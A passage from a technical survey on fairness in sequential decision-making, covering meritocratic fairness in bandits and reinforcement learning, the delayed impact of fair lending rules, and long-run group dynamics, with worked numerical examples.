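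The regret of FairBandits over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{k^3 T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without the fairness rule, the best possible order is about $\sqrt{kT}$, so with ten classes the bound is ten times as large. The extra factor of $k$ arises because a chain of $k$ intervals can stretch over $k$ interval widths, so the worst class in it may be that far below the best. To keep the loss small, the officer needs intervals narrower than about $1/k$, which takes about $k^2$ loans to each class, or $k^3$ in total.

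No fair algorithm can avoid this loss. Joseph and colleagues construct a problem in which the averages rise in small steps from about 1/3 to about 2/3, and any two neighbouring classes have at least a one-in-four chance of being tied. Ruling out a tie between neighbours takes about $k^2$ loans to a class. Until then, the officer has to choose among all $k$ classes at random and loses about 1/6 per round compared with the best class. This lasts at least on the order of $k^3$ rounds, whereas an ordinary learner starts to do better than chance after about $k$ rounds.

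When applicants also differ within a class, the payoff depends on the details of each application. Joseph and colleagues show that fair learning is then about as hard as learning in the "knows what it knows" model, in which a learner must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". If the expected payoff is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, a fair learner needs time polynomial in the number of features. The time can be exponential if applicants repay only when several unknown conditions all hold, such as having a degree and no earlier default.

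This version of the rule assumed one applicant from each of $k$ known groups in every round. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) dropped the groups and compared individuals directly. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) includes known groups in its account of meritocratic fairness, but that assumption applies only to the earlier version. The later analysis also gives a regret bound that becomes informative sooner. With ten features and five groups, this takes about 62,500 rounds instead of 15.6 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

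### Merit as long-run value

Jabbari and colleagues measure merit in an MDP by $Q^*$ so that the rule allows short-term sacrifices. For example, a firm that hires from unfamiliar parts of the applicant pool may be less productive at first but attract stronger applicants later.

Merit is much harder to learn when it is measured by $Q^*$. In a bandit problem, every loan to a class gives direct evidence of that class's merit. In an MDP, $Q^*$ depends on everything that could follow the action under the best later decisions, including what happens in states the learner has never visited.

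A decision-maker that already knows $Q^*$ loses nothing by obeying the rule, because choosing at random among the best actions in each state is both optimal and fair. The rule is therefore a disadvantage only while the decision-maker is still learning. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) describes the earlier paper as showing that meritocratic fairness is incompatible with maximising utility, but this is true only of a learner with limited time.

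The rule compares actions available in the same state, so whom it protects depends on how the actions are defined. If each action is to hire from a particular population, the rule protects each population from unfair treatment relative to the others. If the actions are to lend or to refuse, and each kind of applicant is a separate state, the rule doesn't compare one kind of applicant with another.

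The rule can guarantee little, as the example of the bank with two rounds and two groups shows. Lending is the better action for a strong applicant, so the rule requires only that the bank lend to that applicant with probability at least 1/2. The bank could lend to every strong applicant in group A and to each strong applicant in group B with probability 1/2. If it refused all weak applicants, group A would get 1.6 loans per person and group B would get 0.4.

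The rule also prohibits the bank's best policy under return parity. With a tolerance of 0.2, that policy lends to weak applicants in group B in round 1 with probability 2/3, although refusing them is more profitable. Meritocratic fairness allows a probability of at most 1/2. The bank can satisfy both requirements by also making a few second-round loans to weak applicants in B, but its average profit falls from 1.10 to 1.05. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) reports a similar conflict under a different measure of merit. In its experiments, selection became less meritocratic when the policy also had to satisfy statistical parity (another name for demographic parity).

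### Why a fair learner can need exponential time

Jabbari and colleagues use a chain of $n$ states, $s_1$ to $s_n$, to prove how much the rule limits exploration. In each state the learner can advance to the next state or return to $s_1$. Advancing from $s_n$ means staying there. The reward is 1/2 in every state except $s_n$, where it may be either 1/2 or 1. The learner is not given this value.

If the reward at $s_n$ is 1/2, all rewards are equal, so both actions are equally good in every state and a fair learner must choose them with equal probability. If the reward at $s_n$ is 1, advancing is better. The learner's observations are the same in both cases until it reaches $s_n$, so, except with the small probability $\delta$ that the rule allows for error, it must choose each action with probability 1/2 at every step until then.

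To reach $s_n$ from $s_1$, the coin must come up "advance" $n-1$ times in a row. Let $E_m$ be the expected number of steps to get $m$ advances in a row. The learner first needs $m-1$ in a row, then takes one more step, and with probability 1/2 that step sends it back to the start:

$$E_m = E_{m-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_m = 2E_{m-1} + 2.$$

Since $E_0 = 0$, the solution is $E_m = 2^{m+1} - 2$, and the expected time to reach $s_n$ is $2^n - 2$ steps. With 20 states, that is 1,048,574 steps, whereas a learner without the rule can reach the last state in 19.

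Long runs are typical, so the average is not the result of a few unlucky ones. Any series of 19 steps has a $2^{-19}$ chance of being all advances, so the learner has less than a 2% chance of reaching the end within 10,000 steps. The expected time grows with the number of actions. With three actions, only one of which advances the learner, it is about 1.7 billion steps.

Jabbari and colleagues turn this into a theorem about near-optimality, which requires the learner to visit states that are, on average, almost as valuable as those the optimal policy visits. With $k$ actions, any fair learner needs at least on the order of $k^n$ steps to guarantee this, whereas ordinary algorithms need only a polynomial number of steps in $n$.

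### Two relaxations of the rule

One way to relax the rule is to tolerate small differences in probability. Under approximate-choice fairness, a worse action may have a higher probability than a better one, but by no more than $\alpha$:

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \ \Rightarrow\ \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h) - \alpha.$$

This helps little on the chain. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner can advance with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. The expected time to reach the end of the 20-state chain is still about 190,000 steps and still grows exponentially with the chain's length.

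Approximate-action fairness instead tolerates small differences in merit. The learner may favour one action over another as long as the favoured action is not worse by more than $\alpha$:

$$Q^*(s,a) > Q^*(s,a') + \alpha \ \Rightarrow\ \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h).$$

Ties no longer matter under this rule. Discounting also helps, because the learner may ignore a reward so far away that it can change $Q^*$ by no more than $\alpha$. Jabbari and colleagues show that the time needed can still grow exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of rounds ahead that matter.

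| Rule | Prohibits | Steps needed, at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fairness | favouring any worse action | $k^n$ |
| Approximate-choice fairness | favouring a worse action by more than $\alpha$ in probability | $\big(k/(1+k\alpha)\big)^n$ |
| Approximate-action fairness | favouring an action that is worse by more than $\alpha$ | $k^{c/(1-\gamma)}$ for a constant $c$ between 1/2 and 1 |

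The published proof of the last bound has a gap where it uses the same chain. Advancing on that chain is never worse than returning, so a learner that always advances satisfies approximate-action fairness and reaches the end in $n-1$ steps.

Two chains can repair the argument. The second action in each chain leads to the start of the other chain, and only one of the two last states gives a reward of 1. Until the learner has seen one of those last states, either action could be better by at least $\gamma^n/2$. If $\gamma^n/2$ is more than $\alpha$, the learner has to choose both actions with equal probability in every state. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this applies to chains of up to 15 states, and at 15 states the learner needs 32,766 steps on average to reach the end of a chain. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it applies to chains of up to 31 states, and at 31 states the average is over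 two billion steps.

### Fair-E³

Jabbari and colleagues also give an algorithm, Fair-E³, that satisfies approximate-action fairness in every round with high probability. It adapts E³, by Kearns and Singh, which was the first reinforcement learning algorithm to guarantee near-optimality in polynomial time. Both algorithms divide the states into known and unknown ones. Fair-E³ works as follows:

1. In an unknown state, the learner chooses actions uniformly at random for the next $H$ steps, where $H = \log(\epsilon(1-\gamma))/\log\gamma$ is how far ahead it needs to look for an accuracy of $\epsilon$.
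2. A state becomes known once the learner has followed enough of these random trajectories from it to estimate its reward, its transitions and the $Q^*$ of every action.
3. In known states, the learner rules out each action whose estimated $Q^*$ is more than about $\alpha$ below the best. The actions that remain form the restricted MDP.
4. Within the restricted MDP, the learner computes one policy for reaching an unknown state and another for earning as much as possible in the known states.
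5. If the exploring policy is likely enough to reach an unknown state soon, the learner follows it. Otherwise it follows the earning policy for a fixed period and then decides again.

The random choices in step 1 are fair because every action has the same probability. The restricted MDP keeps the later steps fair. Suppose a known state has three actions with values 5.0, 4.95 and 4.0, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The learner can always choose the second action if it leads towards unknown states, because it is only 0.05 worse than the first. It can't choose the third, even if that is the quickest way to learn something new. The best action is always available, so the restriction doesn't rule out the optimal policy.

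Jabbari and colleagues prove that the learner cannot get stuck with a poor policy in the known states and no fair way to explore. If no policy in the known states is nearly optimal, then the optimal policy must often leave those states. The restricted MDP keeps every action that the optimal policy uses, so the exploring policy can also reach an unknown state with reasonable probability.

The slowest part of Fair-E³ is making a state known. E³ needs only the state's rewards and transitions, but Fair-E³ also needs $Q^*$ for each action before it can favour any of them. It estimates $Q^*$ from random trajectories, and a trajectory is evidence about a policy only if its random actions match the ones that policy would choose. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the trajectories are about 44 steps long, so the chance of a match is one in $2^{44}$, or about one in 18 trillion.

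Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, Jabbari and colleagues bound the number of steps to near-optimality by

$$\frac{k^{5+1/(1-\gamma)}}{(1-\gamma)^{12}} \cdot \frac{T^* n^5}{\kappa^4 \epsilon^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, and $T^*$ is the time the optimal policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern of states. The bound is polynomial in everything except $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $T^*$ stays the same, doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32, whereas under exact fairness adding a single state to the chain doubles the time.

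However, the exponent appears to be too small. By the paper's definition, the number of trajectories needed to make a state known grows as $k^H$, and $H$ is larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$ by a logarithmic factor. In the example, $H$ is 44, while $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise the bound and ran no experiments, so Fair-E³ is better read as a proof that approximate fairness avoids exponential growth in the number of states than as a method a lender could use.

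### Optimistic exploration

Meritocratic fairness conflicts directly with optimistic exploration, which most efficient learning algorithms use, including the one by Efroni and colleagues. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, for example, explore optimistically by choosing the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end.

Suppose the average payoff of class 1 is between 0.78 and 0.82 and that of class 2 is between 0.65 and 0.85. An optimistic officer chooses class 2, which is unfair to class 1 if the true averages are 0.80 and 0.75. An officer who compares the midpoints chooses class 1, which is unfair to class 2 if its true average is 0.84. Only choosing each class with equal probability is certain to be fair. A limit on the difference in group returns leaves more room to explore, and the certified learner of Satija and colleagues can use optimistic estimates of its profit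 with cautious estimates of the gap between groups.

*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* simulates how optimism affects individuals. In each of 10,000 rounds, a UCB learner considered ten applicants and accepted everyone who might be worth accepting. Joseph and colleagues counted an applicant as mistreated if the learner rejected that applicant but accepted a worse one in the same round. This happened to nearly 400 applicants, or about 0.4%.

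In a second simulation, between 80% and 95% of applicants came from a majority group. Majority members were more likely to be mistreated because the learner's estimates for the minority were less certain, and it resolved that uncertainty in the minority's favor.

That preference can be an advantage. Gajane and colleagues describe a hiring study by Li and colleagues, who applied a UCB method to data on 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. The method more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected for interview, and the selected applicants were more likely to be hired. Methods that relied only on past data also improved hiring rates, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

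Meritocratic fairness would prohibit the UCB method from favouring uncertain candidates, though a fair learner would still have to give them the same chance as better-known candidates until it could tell who was better qualified. Joseph and colleagues note that one can also apply the rule in one direction only, so that it protects better-qualified members of a disadvantaged group from losing out to worse-qualified outsiders, but not the reverse. A learner could then explore optimistically in the disadvantaged group's favour.

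### Objections to the rule

Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition permits what they call "conditional discrimination". It prohibits favouring the worse option but doesn't require favouring the better one. Suppose a firm chooses each day between one applicant from group A and one from group B, and each is the better applicant half the time. The firm could hire the applicant from A whenever that person is better, and toss a coin whenever the applicant from B is better. Group A would then get 75% of the jobs.

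A firm that only wanted to maximise its reward would have no reason to do this, since every coin toss reduces that reward. But a fairness rule should also restrain firms with other motives, and this one only partly does.

A deeper objection is that merit here means value to the decision-maker. If past disadvantage has made members of one group less profitable to lend to, a bank can satisfy the rule while refusing them indefinitely. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) credits Kasy and Abebe with the general criticism that fairness among people of equal "merit" can reinforce existing inequality instead of questioning it. Joseph and colleagues concede that their definition is not guaranteed to correct for past inequities or biased data, and that it assumes an accurate relation between a person's features and true quality.

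"Fairness in Reinforcement Learning" defends its meritocratic rule as necessary for fairness but not sufficient. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because any stricter rule would slow learning at least as much. It also makes Fair-E³ a weaker achievement, because the algorithm satisfies only an approximate form of this minimal requirement.

Both papers also defend applying the rule to every decision. If unfairness were allowed in 1% of decisions, that 1% could include every decision about a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and the papers report no clear way to relax the rule without allowing this. This is a good argument against a simple quota of unfair decisions, but a weaker one against limits that apply to each group separately.

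### Later alternatives

Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object that meritocratic fairness lets a group that is slightly better on average win every time. In their example, one option always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Meritocratic fairness allows the decision-maker to choose the first option always. Liu and colleagues propose choosing each option as often as it would turn out best, which here means 60% and 40% of the time. This lowers the average reward from 1.0 to 0.92 permanently, even if the decision-maker knows all the probabilities. During learning, the decision-maker may deviate from the right proportions, but the total deviation grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

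Other papers make the chance of selection proportional to merit. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) calls this rule "meritocratic fairness". It differs from the rule of Joseph and colleagues, since always choosing the best option satisfies their rule but violates the proportional one.

*Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (Sood, Jain and Gujar, 2024) applies a proportional rule to people whose condition changes over time, such as patients whom a health service can call. It defines merit as the long-run benefit of help, which here is the patient's chance of being in good health if the service always calls, minus the chance if it never does. If calls raise one patient's chance from 0.5 to 0.8 and another's from 0.8 to 0.9, their merits are 0.3 and 0.1, and in the simplest version the first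 patient gets 75% of the calls. This definition measures value to the person, which answers the objection that the rule serves only the decision-maker.

When the service can make one call at a time, the learner's total deviation from the fair proportions grows only as $\sqrt{T \ln T}$ over $T$ episodes. The learner avoids the exponential learning time because it may be somewhat unfair while it learns, and because it needs to know only what happens to each patient with constant help and with no help, rather than the value of the best possible plan.

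Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, allow treatment to change gradually with the evidence. If A is at least as good as B with probability 0.7, a fair policy must treat A at least as well as B with probability at least 0.7, and doesn't have to treat the two alike until it is almost certain. Singh and colleagues study rankings, but the same idea would help on the chain. A learner that was 90% sure in every state that advancing was better could advance 90% of the time, and would reach the end of the 20-state chain in about 64 steps on average. However, the probabilities depend on the decision-maker's prior beliefs, so a prejudiced prior could justify prejudiced treatment. Singh and colleagues say that the model should ideally be open to audit.

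Another approach is to keep the original rule and look for easier problems. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies a fixed set of options whose payoffs depend linearly on the features of randomly arriving users, and requires fairness for every possible user in every round. This requirement raises the growth of the best achievable regret from $\log T$ to $\log^2 T$, a factor of about 14 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. The result assumes that each option is clearly the best for some share of users, so the learner keeps getting data on every option.

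Zhang and Wang also show that a small amount of tampering with the rewards, such as fake ratings, can make a learner persistently unfair without changing how fast its regret grows. A platform that monitored only its earnings might therefore not notice the unfairness.

Their result does not carry over to MDPs, because it depends on users arriving independently of earlier decisions. On the chain, the learner's own choices determine whether it ever sees the state that matters. Jabbari and colleagues ask whether any meaningful notion of fairness allows learning in an MDP in time polynomial in all parameters. Limits on group returns come close to meeting this standard. Satija and colleagues prove a regret bound for such limits that is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, but the bound requires a fair starting policy with known slack, and the limits protect only the average member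 of each group.

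## How decisions that are fair at each step can widen gaps over time

A bank that applies demographic parity or equality of opportunity separately in each round ignores how its loans change borrowers' finances. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when such a rule leaves a disadvantaged group worse off than no fairness rule would.

### The outcome curve

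In their model, an applicant with credit score $x$ repays a loan with probability $p(x)$, which rises with the score. The bank gains $u_+$ if the borrower repays and loses $u_-$ if the borrower defaults. The borrower's score rises by $c_+$ after repayment and falls by $c_-$ after a default. The expected profit and the expected change in score are

$$u(x) = u_+\,p(x) - u_-\,(1-p(x)), \qquad \Delta(x) = c_+\,p(x) - c_-\,(1-p(x)).$$

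A refusal leaves the score unchanged, unlike in Wen and colleagues' model. Liu and colleagues argue that a refused application damages a real credit score much less than a default does.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score if the probability of repayment, $p(x)$, is above 2/3. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, lending is profitable only above 0.8. Liu and colleagues assume in general that the bank's cut-off is stricter, because the bank risks the whole principal to earn only the interest. Applicants between the two cut-offs would benefit from a loan on average, but the bank would lose money on them. Jabbari and Wang, who extend the model to many rounds, call them investment candidates.

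Suppose the bank lends to a fraction $r$ of a group, starting with the highest scores. If $x(s)$ is the score of the person a fraction $s$ of the way down the ranking, the group's mean score changes by

$$\Delta\mu(r) = \int_0^r \Delta(x(s))\,ds.$$

This is the outcome curve. Its slope at $r$ is $\Delta(x(r))$, the expected change for the last person to get a loan. That person's score falls as $r$ increases, so the slope can only fall and the curve is concave. It rises from zero, peaks where the last borrower repays with probability 2/3, and then falls.

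Just past the peak, the extra loans hurt the people who get them on average, but the group's mean score still improves because of the gains among stronger borrowers. At the harm threshold, the losses cancel the gains and the mean stays the same, and beyond it the mean falls. A bank with no fairness constraint stops before the peak, so it never lowers the group's mean score, but it may raise it less than it could. A fairness rule helps the group if it moves the bank towards the peak and harms it if it moves the bank too far past it.

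### A case of over-lending

In an invented example, each group has three kinds of applicant. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default.

| Chance of repayment | Share of group A | Share of group B | Profit per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 20% | 0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 20% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 60% | −3.0 | −105 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to 70% of group A and 20% of group B, and B's mean score rises by $0.2 \times 52.5 = 10.5$ points. B's outcome curve peaks at a lending rate of 40%, where the mean rises by 12 points, and falls to zero at about 51%.

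Under demographic parity, the bank has to use the same lending rate for both groups. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants. Between 40% and 70%, raising the rate brings in strong applicants from A and the weakest applicants from B. Per unit of the rate, the bank gains $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ on A and loses $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ on B. It therefore raises the rate to 70%, and B's mean score falls by 19.5 points. The gap between the groups' mean scores widens by 56 points, compared with 26 points without the constraint.

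If B made up 20% of applicants, the gain would be 0.4 and the loss 0.6, so the bank would lend to 40% of each group. B's mean would rise by 12 points, the largest possible increase. The bank switches to this policy once B exceeds one seventh of applicants. A smaller group is at greater risk because the bank can afford to lose money on its members to keep lending to the larger group.

Requiring equality of opportunity makes the bank more cautious. The top two kinds of applicant in group B include 73% of the members who would repay. To reach more of them, the bank would have to lend to the group's weakest applicants, only one in five of whom would repay. When B is 10% of applicants, the bank prefers to turn away some strong applicants in A. When B is 5%, it lends to the weakest applicants in B instead.

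| Group B's share of applicants | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +10.5 | −19.5 | −4.2 |
| 10% | +10.5 | −19.5 | +12.0 |
| 20% | +10.5 | +12.0 | +12.0 |

The table gives the change in group B's mean score. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. They also give conditions under which equality of opportunity avoids a decline that demographic parity causes, such as certain cases where the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but different means. They found the reverse in other settings, so neither criterion is always safer.

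Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of group B always repay and the rest never do, while half of group A repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.6. An unconstrained bank lends to 30% of B and 50% of A. It therefore lends to everyone in B who would repay, but to only 60% of those in A who would. If the groups are of equal size, the bank's most profitable way to equalise these two rates is to refuse 40% of B's reliable borrowers, which cuts lending to B from 30% to 18%. Demographic parity never lowers lending in this way to the group that had the lower lending rate to begin with.

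The case for either criterion is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. The bank then lends that group too little to begin with, so a rule that pushes it to lend more is less likely to overshoot.

Liu and colleagues also suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's mean score directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example where B makes up 10% of applicants, the bank could lend to 40% of B and still lend to 70% of A. Its profit would fall only from 0.325 to 0.315 per applicant. But the bank would need to know $\Delta(x)$, which neither one-shot criterion requires.

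### Results with FICO scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. They estimated repayment rates from the data, counting a person as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed the score changes of +75 and −150.

When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score, while equality of opportunity and unconstrained lending raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered it. At that ratio a loan is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 0.91, so the bank lends less to everyone and an equal lending rate is less likely to exceed the harm threshold.

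### Running the model for many steps

Srinivasan's *ML-fairness-gym* (2020) describes a 2020 simulation study in which D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to many steps. Borrowers could apply again, and the bank's later decisions depended on their updated scores. According to SwissCognitive's *Google's New ML Fairness Gym Has a Clear Mission* (2020), a bank that followed equality of opportunity lent too much to the disadvantaged group, sometimes using a lower threshold than a profit-maximising bank would. That group's scores fell more than the other group's, and the gap widened. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, found a similar delayed harm in a newer lending simulator.

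In the one-step test on FICO scores, by contrast, equality of opportunity caused no decline. That test measured only the first change in scores, but over many steps the bank keeps adjusting its thresholds to scores that its own loans have changed.

The simulations also showed that equality of opportunity at every step does not guarantee it overall. Suppose the bank lends to 50% of the people who would repay in each group in year 1, and to 80% in year 2. Group A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the bank lends to 290 of A's 400 (72.5%) but only 230 of B's 400 (57.5%). Srinivasan identifies this as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears when the subgroups are combined. Limiting the gap in acceptance rates avoids this problem if everyone applies in each round, because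 the size of each group then stays the same.

### The same rule under different dynamics

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied where a population settles if a bank maximises each round's profit under the same criterion indefinitely. The bank sees a feature, such as a credit score, but not whether the applicant is qualified. Let $T_{yd}$ be the chance that a person is qualified in the next round, where $y$ is 1 if the person is qualified now and $d$ is 1 if the person gets a loan. The qualified share of a group, $\alpha_t$, then follows

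$$\alpha_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,g_0 + \alpha_t\,g_1,$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the averages of $T_{yd}$ over the decisions that unqualified and qualified members receive. If the share settles, it settles at $g_0/(g_0 + 1 - g_1)$.

A loan may give people resources that help them become or stay qualified, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or it may reduce their incentive to make an effort, which they call "lack of motivation". Suppose the bank approves a fraction $a$ of group B at random. If a loan raises the chance of being qualified next time from 0.1 to 0.3 for unqualified people and from 0.7 to 0.9 for qualified people, the long-run qualified share is $0.25 + 0.5a$. If a loan instead lowers these chances from 0.3 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 0.7, the share is $0.75 - 0.5a$.

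Raising B's approval rate from 30% to 60% therefore increases the qualified share of the group from 40% to 55% in the first case and reduces it from 60% to 45% in the second. If 80% of group A is qualified throughout, the gap between the groups shrinks from 40 to 25 percentage points in the first case and grows from 20 to 35 in the second.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for demographic parity and equality of opportunity, assuming that each has a single equilibrium. When the features are equally informative about both groups but the groups respond differently to decisions, neither criterion can widen the long-run gap if the leg-up effect dominates, or narrow it if lack of motivation dominates. They also show that if the groups would have become equally qualified without any constraint, but their features are distributed differently, imposing either criterion makes them unequally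 qualified.

In a simulation based on FICO scores, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the leg-up effect dominates, meaning that a loan makes an unqualified person more likely to be qualified later. When both groups responded to decisions in the same way, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates, while equality of opportunity sometimes increased the gap. Liu and colleagues had found demographic parity more harmful than equality of opportunity on FICO scores. The two studies measure different outcomes and make opposite assumptions about weak applicants. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a loan lowers a weak applicant's expected score.

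A population may also never reach a stable state. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations based on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in which people with a high predicted risk were incarcerated. When incarceration reduced later reoffending, the reoffending rate oscillated in 29% of the settings they tried.

Some gaps would also remain under any lending rule. In the leg-up illustration, group B's qualified share can never exceed 75%, even if everyone gets a loan. If group A's share never falls below 80%, the bank cannot make the groups equal by changing whom it accepts. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the transition probabilities themselves, for example by supporting both refused and accepted applicants.

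### Groups that leave

So far, the groups have kept their sizes. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider a service, such as speech recognition, whose users stop using it if it works badly for them. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users, suffers an average error of $R_k$ and gains $b_k$ new users per round, then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

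where $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the error rises. The provider retrains its model each round to minimise the average error over current users. A group that shrinks has less weight in that average, so the next model serves it worse and more of its members leave.

In one of their examples, the model makes a single guess $\theta$, which users in one group want to be 1 and users in the other want to be −1. The error $R$ is the squared distance between the guess and what the user wants, and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group stays each round. When the groups are equal in size, the best guess is 0 and both have an error of 1. If the first group grows to 55% of users, the best guess moves to 0.1. The errors become 0.81 and 1.21, so 44% of the first group stay but only 30% of the second. If both groups gain the same number of new users each round, a small difference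 in size initially grows by about 10% per round, so the fair starting point is unstable.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with equal numbers of users from two groups and similar, high accuracy for both. Chance fluctuations gave one group slightly fewer users, and after 500 rounds it had almost none. They propose training the model on its worst-served users instead, by ignoring errors below a cut-off and giving extra weight to large ones. In their simulation, this kept accuracy for the minority at about 80%, and the provider does not need to know who belongs to which group. But they advise against the method for loans or admissions, because the worst-served users may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

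A fairness constraint can prevent this kind of decline if it equalises whatever makes people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that when errors drive people away, equalising errors across groups keeps each group's share of users stable, but other common criteria can let one group dwindle. In lending, people may leave because they are refused. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals.

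### Evidence for the assumed dynamics

There is evidence that groups start from unequal positions. The Philadelphia Fed found that, at any single credit-score threshold, applicants who would repay a loan are less likely to qualify if they come from low- and moderate-income areas. Evidence on how decisions change people afterwards is much weaker.

The assumption that repayment raises a credit score and default lowers it is reasonable, but the results also depend on the amounts. In the over-lending example, if a default lowered a score by 75 points instead of 150, demographic parity would raise group B's mean score by 4.5 points instead of lowering it by 19.5. A lender also cannot easily check how loans would affect the people a fairness rule would newly accept, because it has no repayment records for applicants it refused. Palit and colleagues note that standard credit datasets are snapshots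 taken under one acceptance rule, so they cannot show how people respond to a different one. An experiment could show this, but it might require a lender to use rules it expects to cause harm.

Zhang and colleagues cite studies of group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. These studies support a leg-up effect for loans that come with such help, but not necessarily for loans without it.

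Hashimoto and colleagues measured retention, though not in lending. They had 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, copy tweets with the help of an autocomplete system and say whether they would keep using it. For tweets in African-American English, 70% said yes when the system had ordinary training and 85% when it was trained with the proposed method. However, the researchers assigned the tweets regardless of how participants themselves wrote, and simulated the later rounds from these answers.

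They also say that feedback loops have been observed in predictive policing and credit markets. For both claims they cite a paper on credit markets by Fuster and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues describe as using a static model without feedback. For policing, Liu and colleagues cite work by Ensign and colleagues on a loop in which heavier policing of a neighbourhood leads to more recorded crime there, which then brings in more police. That work is also a mathematical analysis. Zhang and colleagues start their reoffending simulations from real data, but they test many possible effects of incarceration instead of estimating the actual one.

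For hiring, Liu and colleagues cite Hu and Chen's theoretical model of the labour market. Li and colleagues' hiring study used real data, but it did not measure whether rejection made people less qualified or less likely to apply again.

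## Constraining long-run outcomes instead of single decisions

A lender can try to prevent widening gaps by constraining the long-run result directly. It first has to choose which result to measure, because a policy can meet one long-run criterion exactly and fail another badly.

### Equal totals

Return parity limits the difference between the groups' total benefits. Chi and colleagues prove an upper bound on that difference with three terms:

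$$|J_0 - J_1| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_{s,a}|\rho_0-\rho_1| + \rho_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\|\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_1(\cdot\mid s)\|_1\big] + d(\mu_0,\mu_1)\Big).$$

The terms measure how differently the same decision benefits the two groups, how differently the bank treats people in the same state, and how differently the groups spend their time across states. Here $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest possible benefit and $\mu_z$ is the discounted share of time that group $z$ spends in each state. The distance $d$ is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function in a chosen set. That set must include the groups' expected benefits.

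Suppose that 80% of group A and 60% of group B are strong in every round, whatever the bank does, and that the bank lends only to strong applicants. If each loan counts as 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 8 and 6. Only the last term of the bound is above zero, and it gives exactly the true gap of 2. (The simplified formula that Chi and colleagues print for this case omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which would give 0.2.)

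Now suppose the bank also lends to half of the weak applicants in B. Both groups' returns are then 8, so the gap disappears, but the bound rises to 4 because the bank now treats weak applicants differently in the two groups. Making the groups' states and treatment alike is therefore sufficient for return parity but not necessary.

Chi and colleagues use this approach for recommender systems. Their method encodes each group's states with a neural network and trains the encoders to give the two groups similar encodings. In tests with simulated users based on film and book ratings, aligning the encodings more often reduced the gap in user satisfaction but lowered total satisfaction in every setting. The method is only loosely connected to the theorem, because an encoder can make the encodings similar without changing what happens to the groups.

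### Equal rates over the whole period

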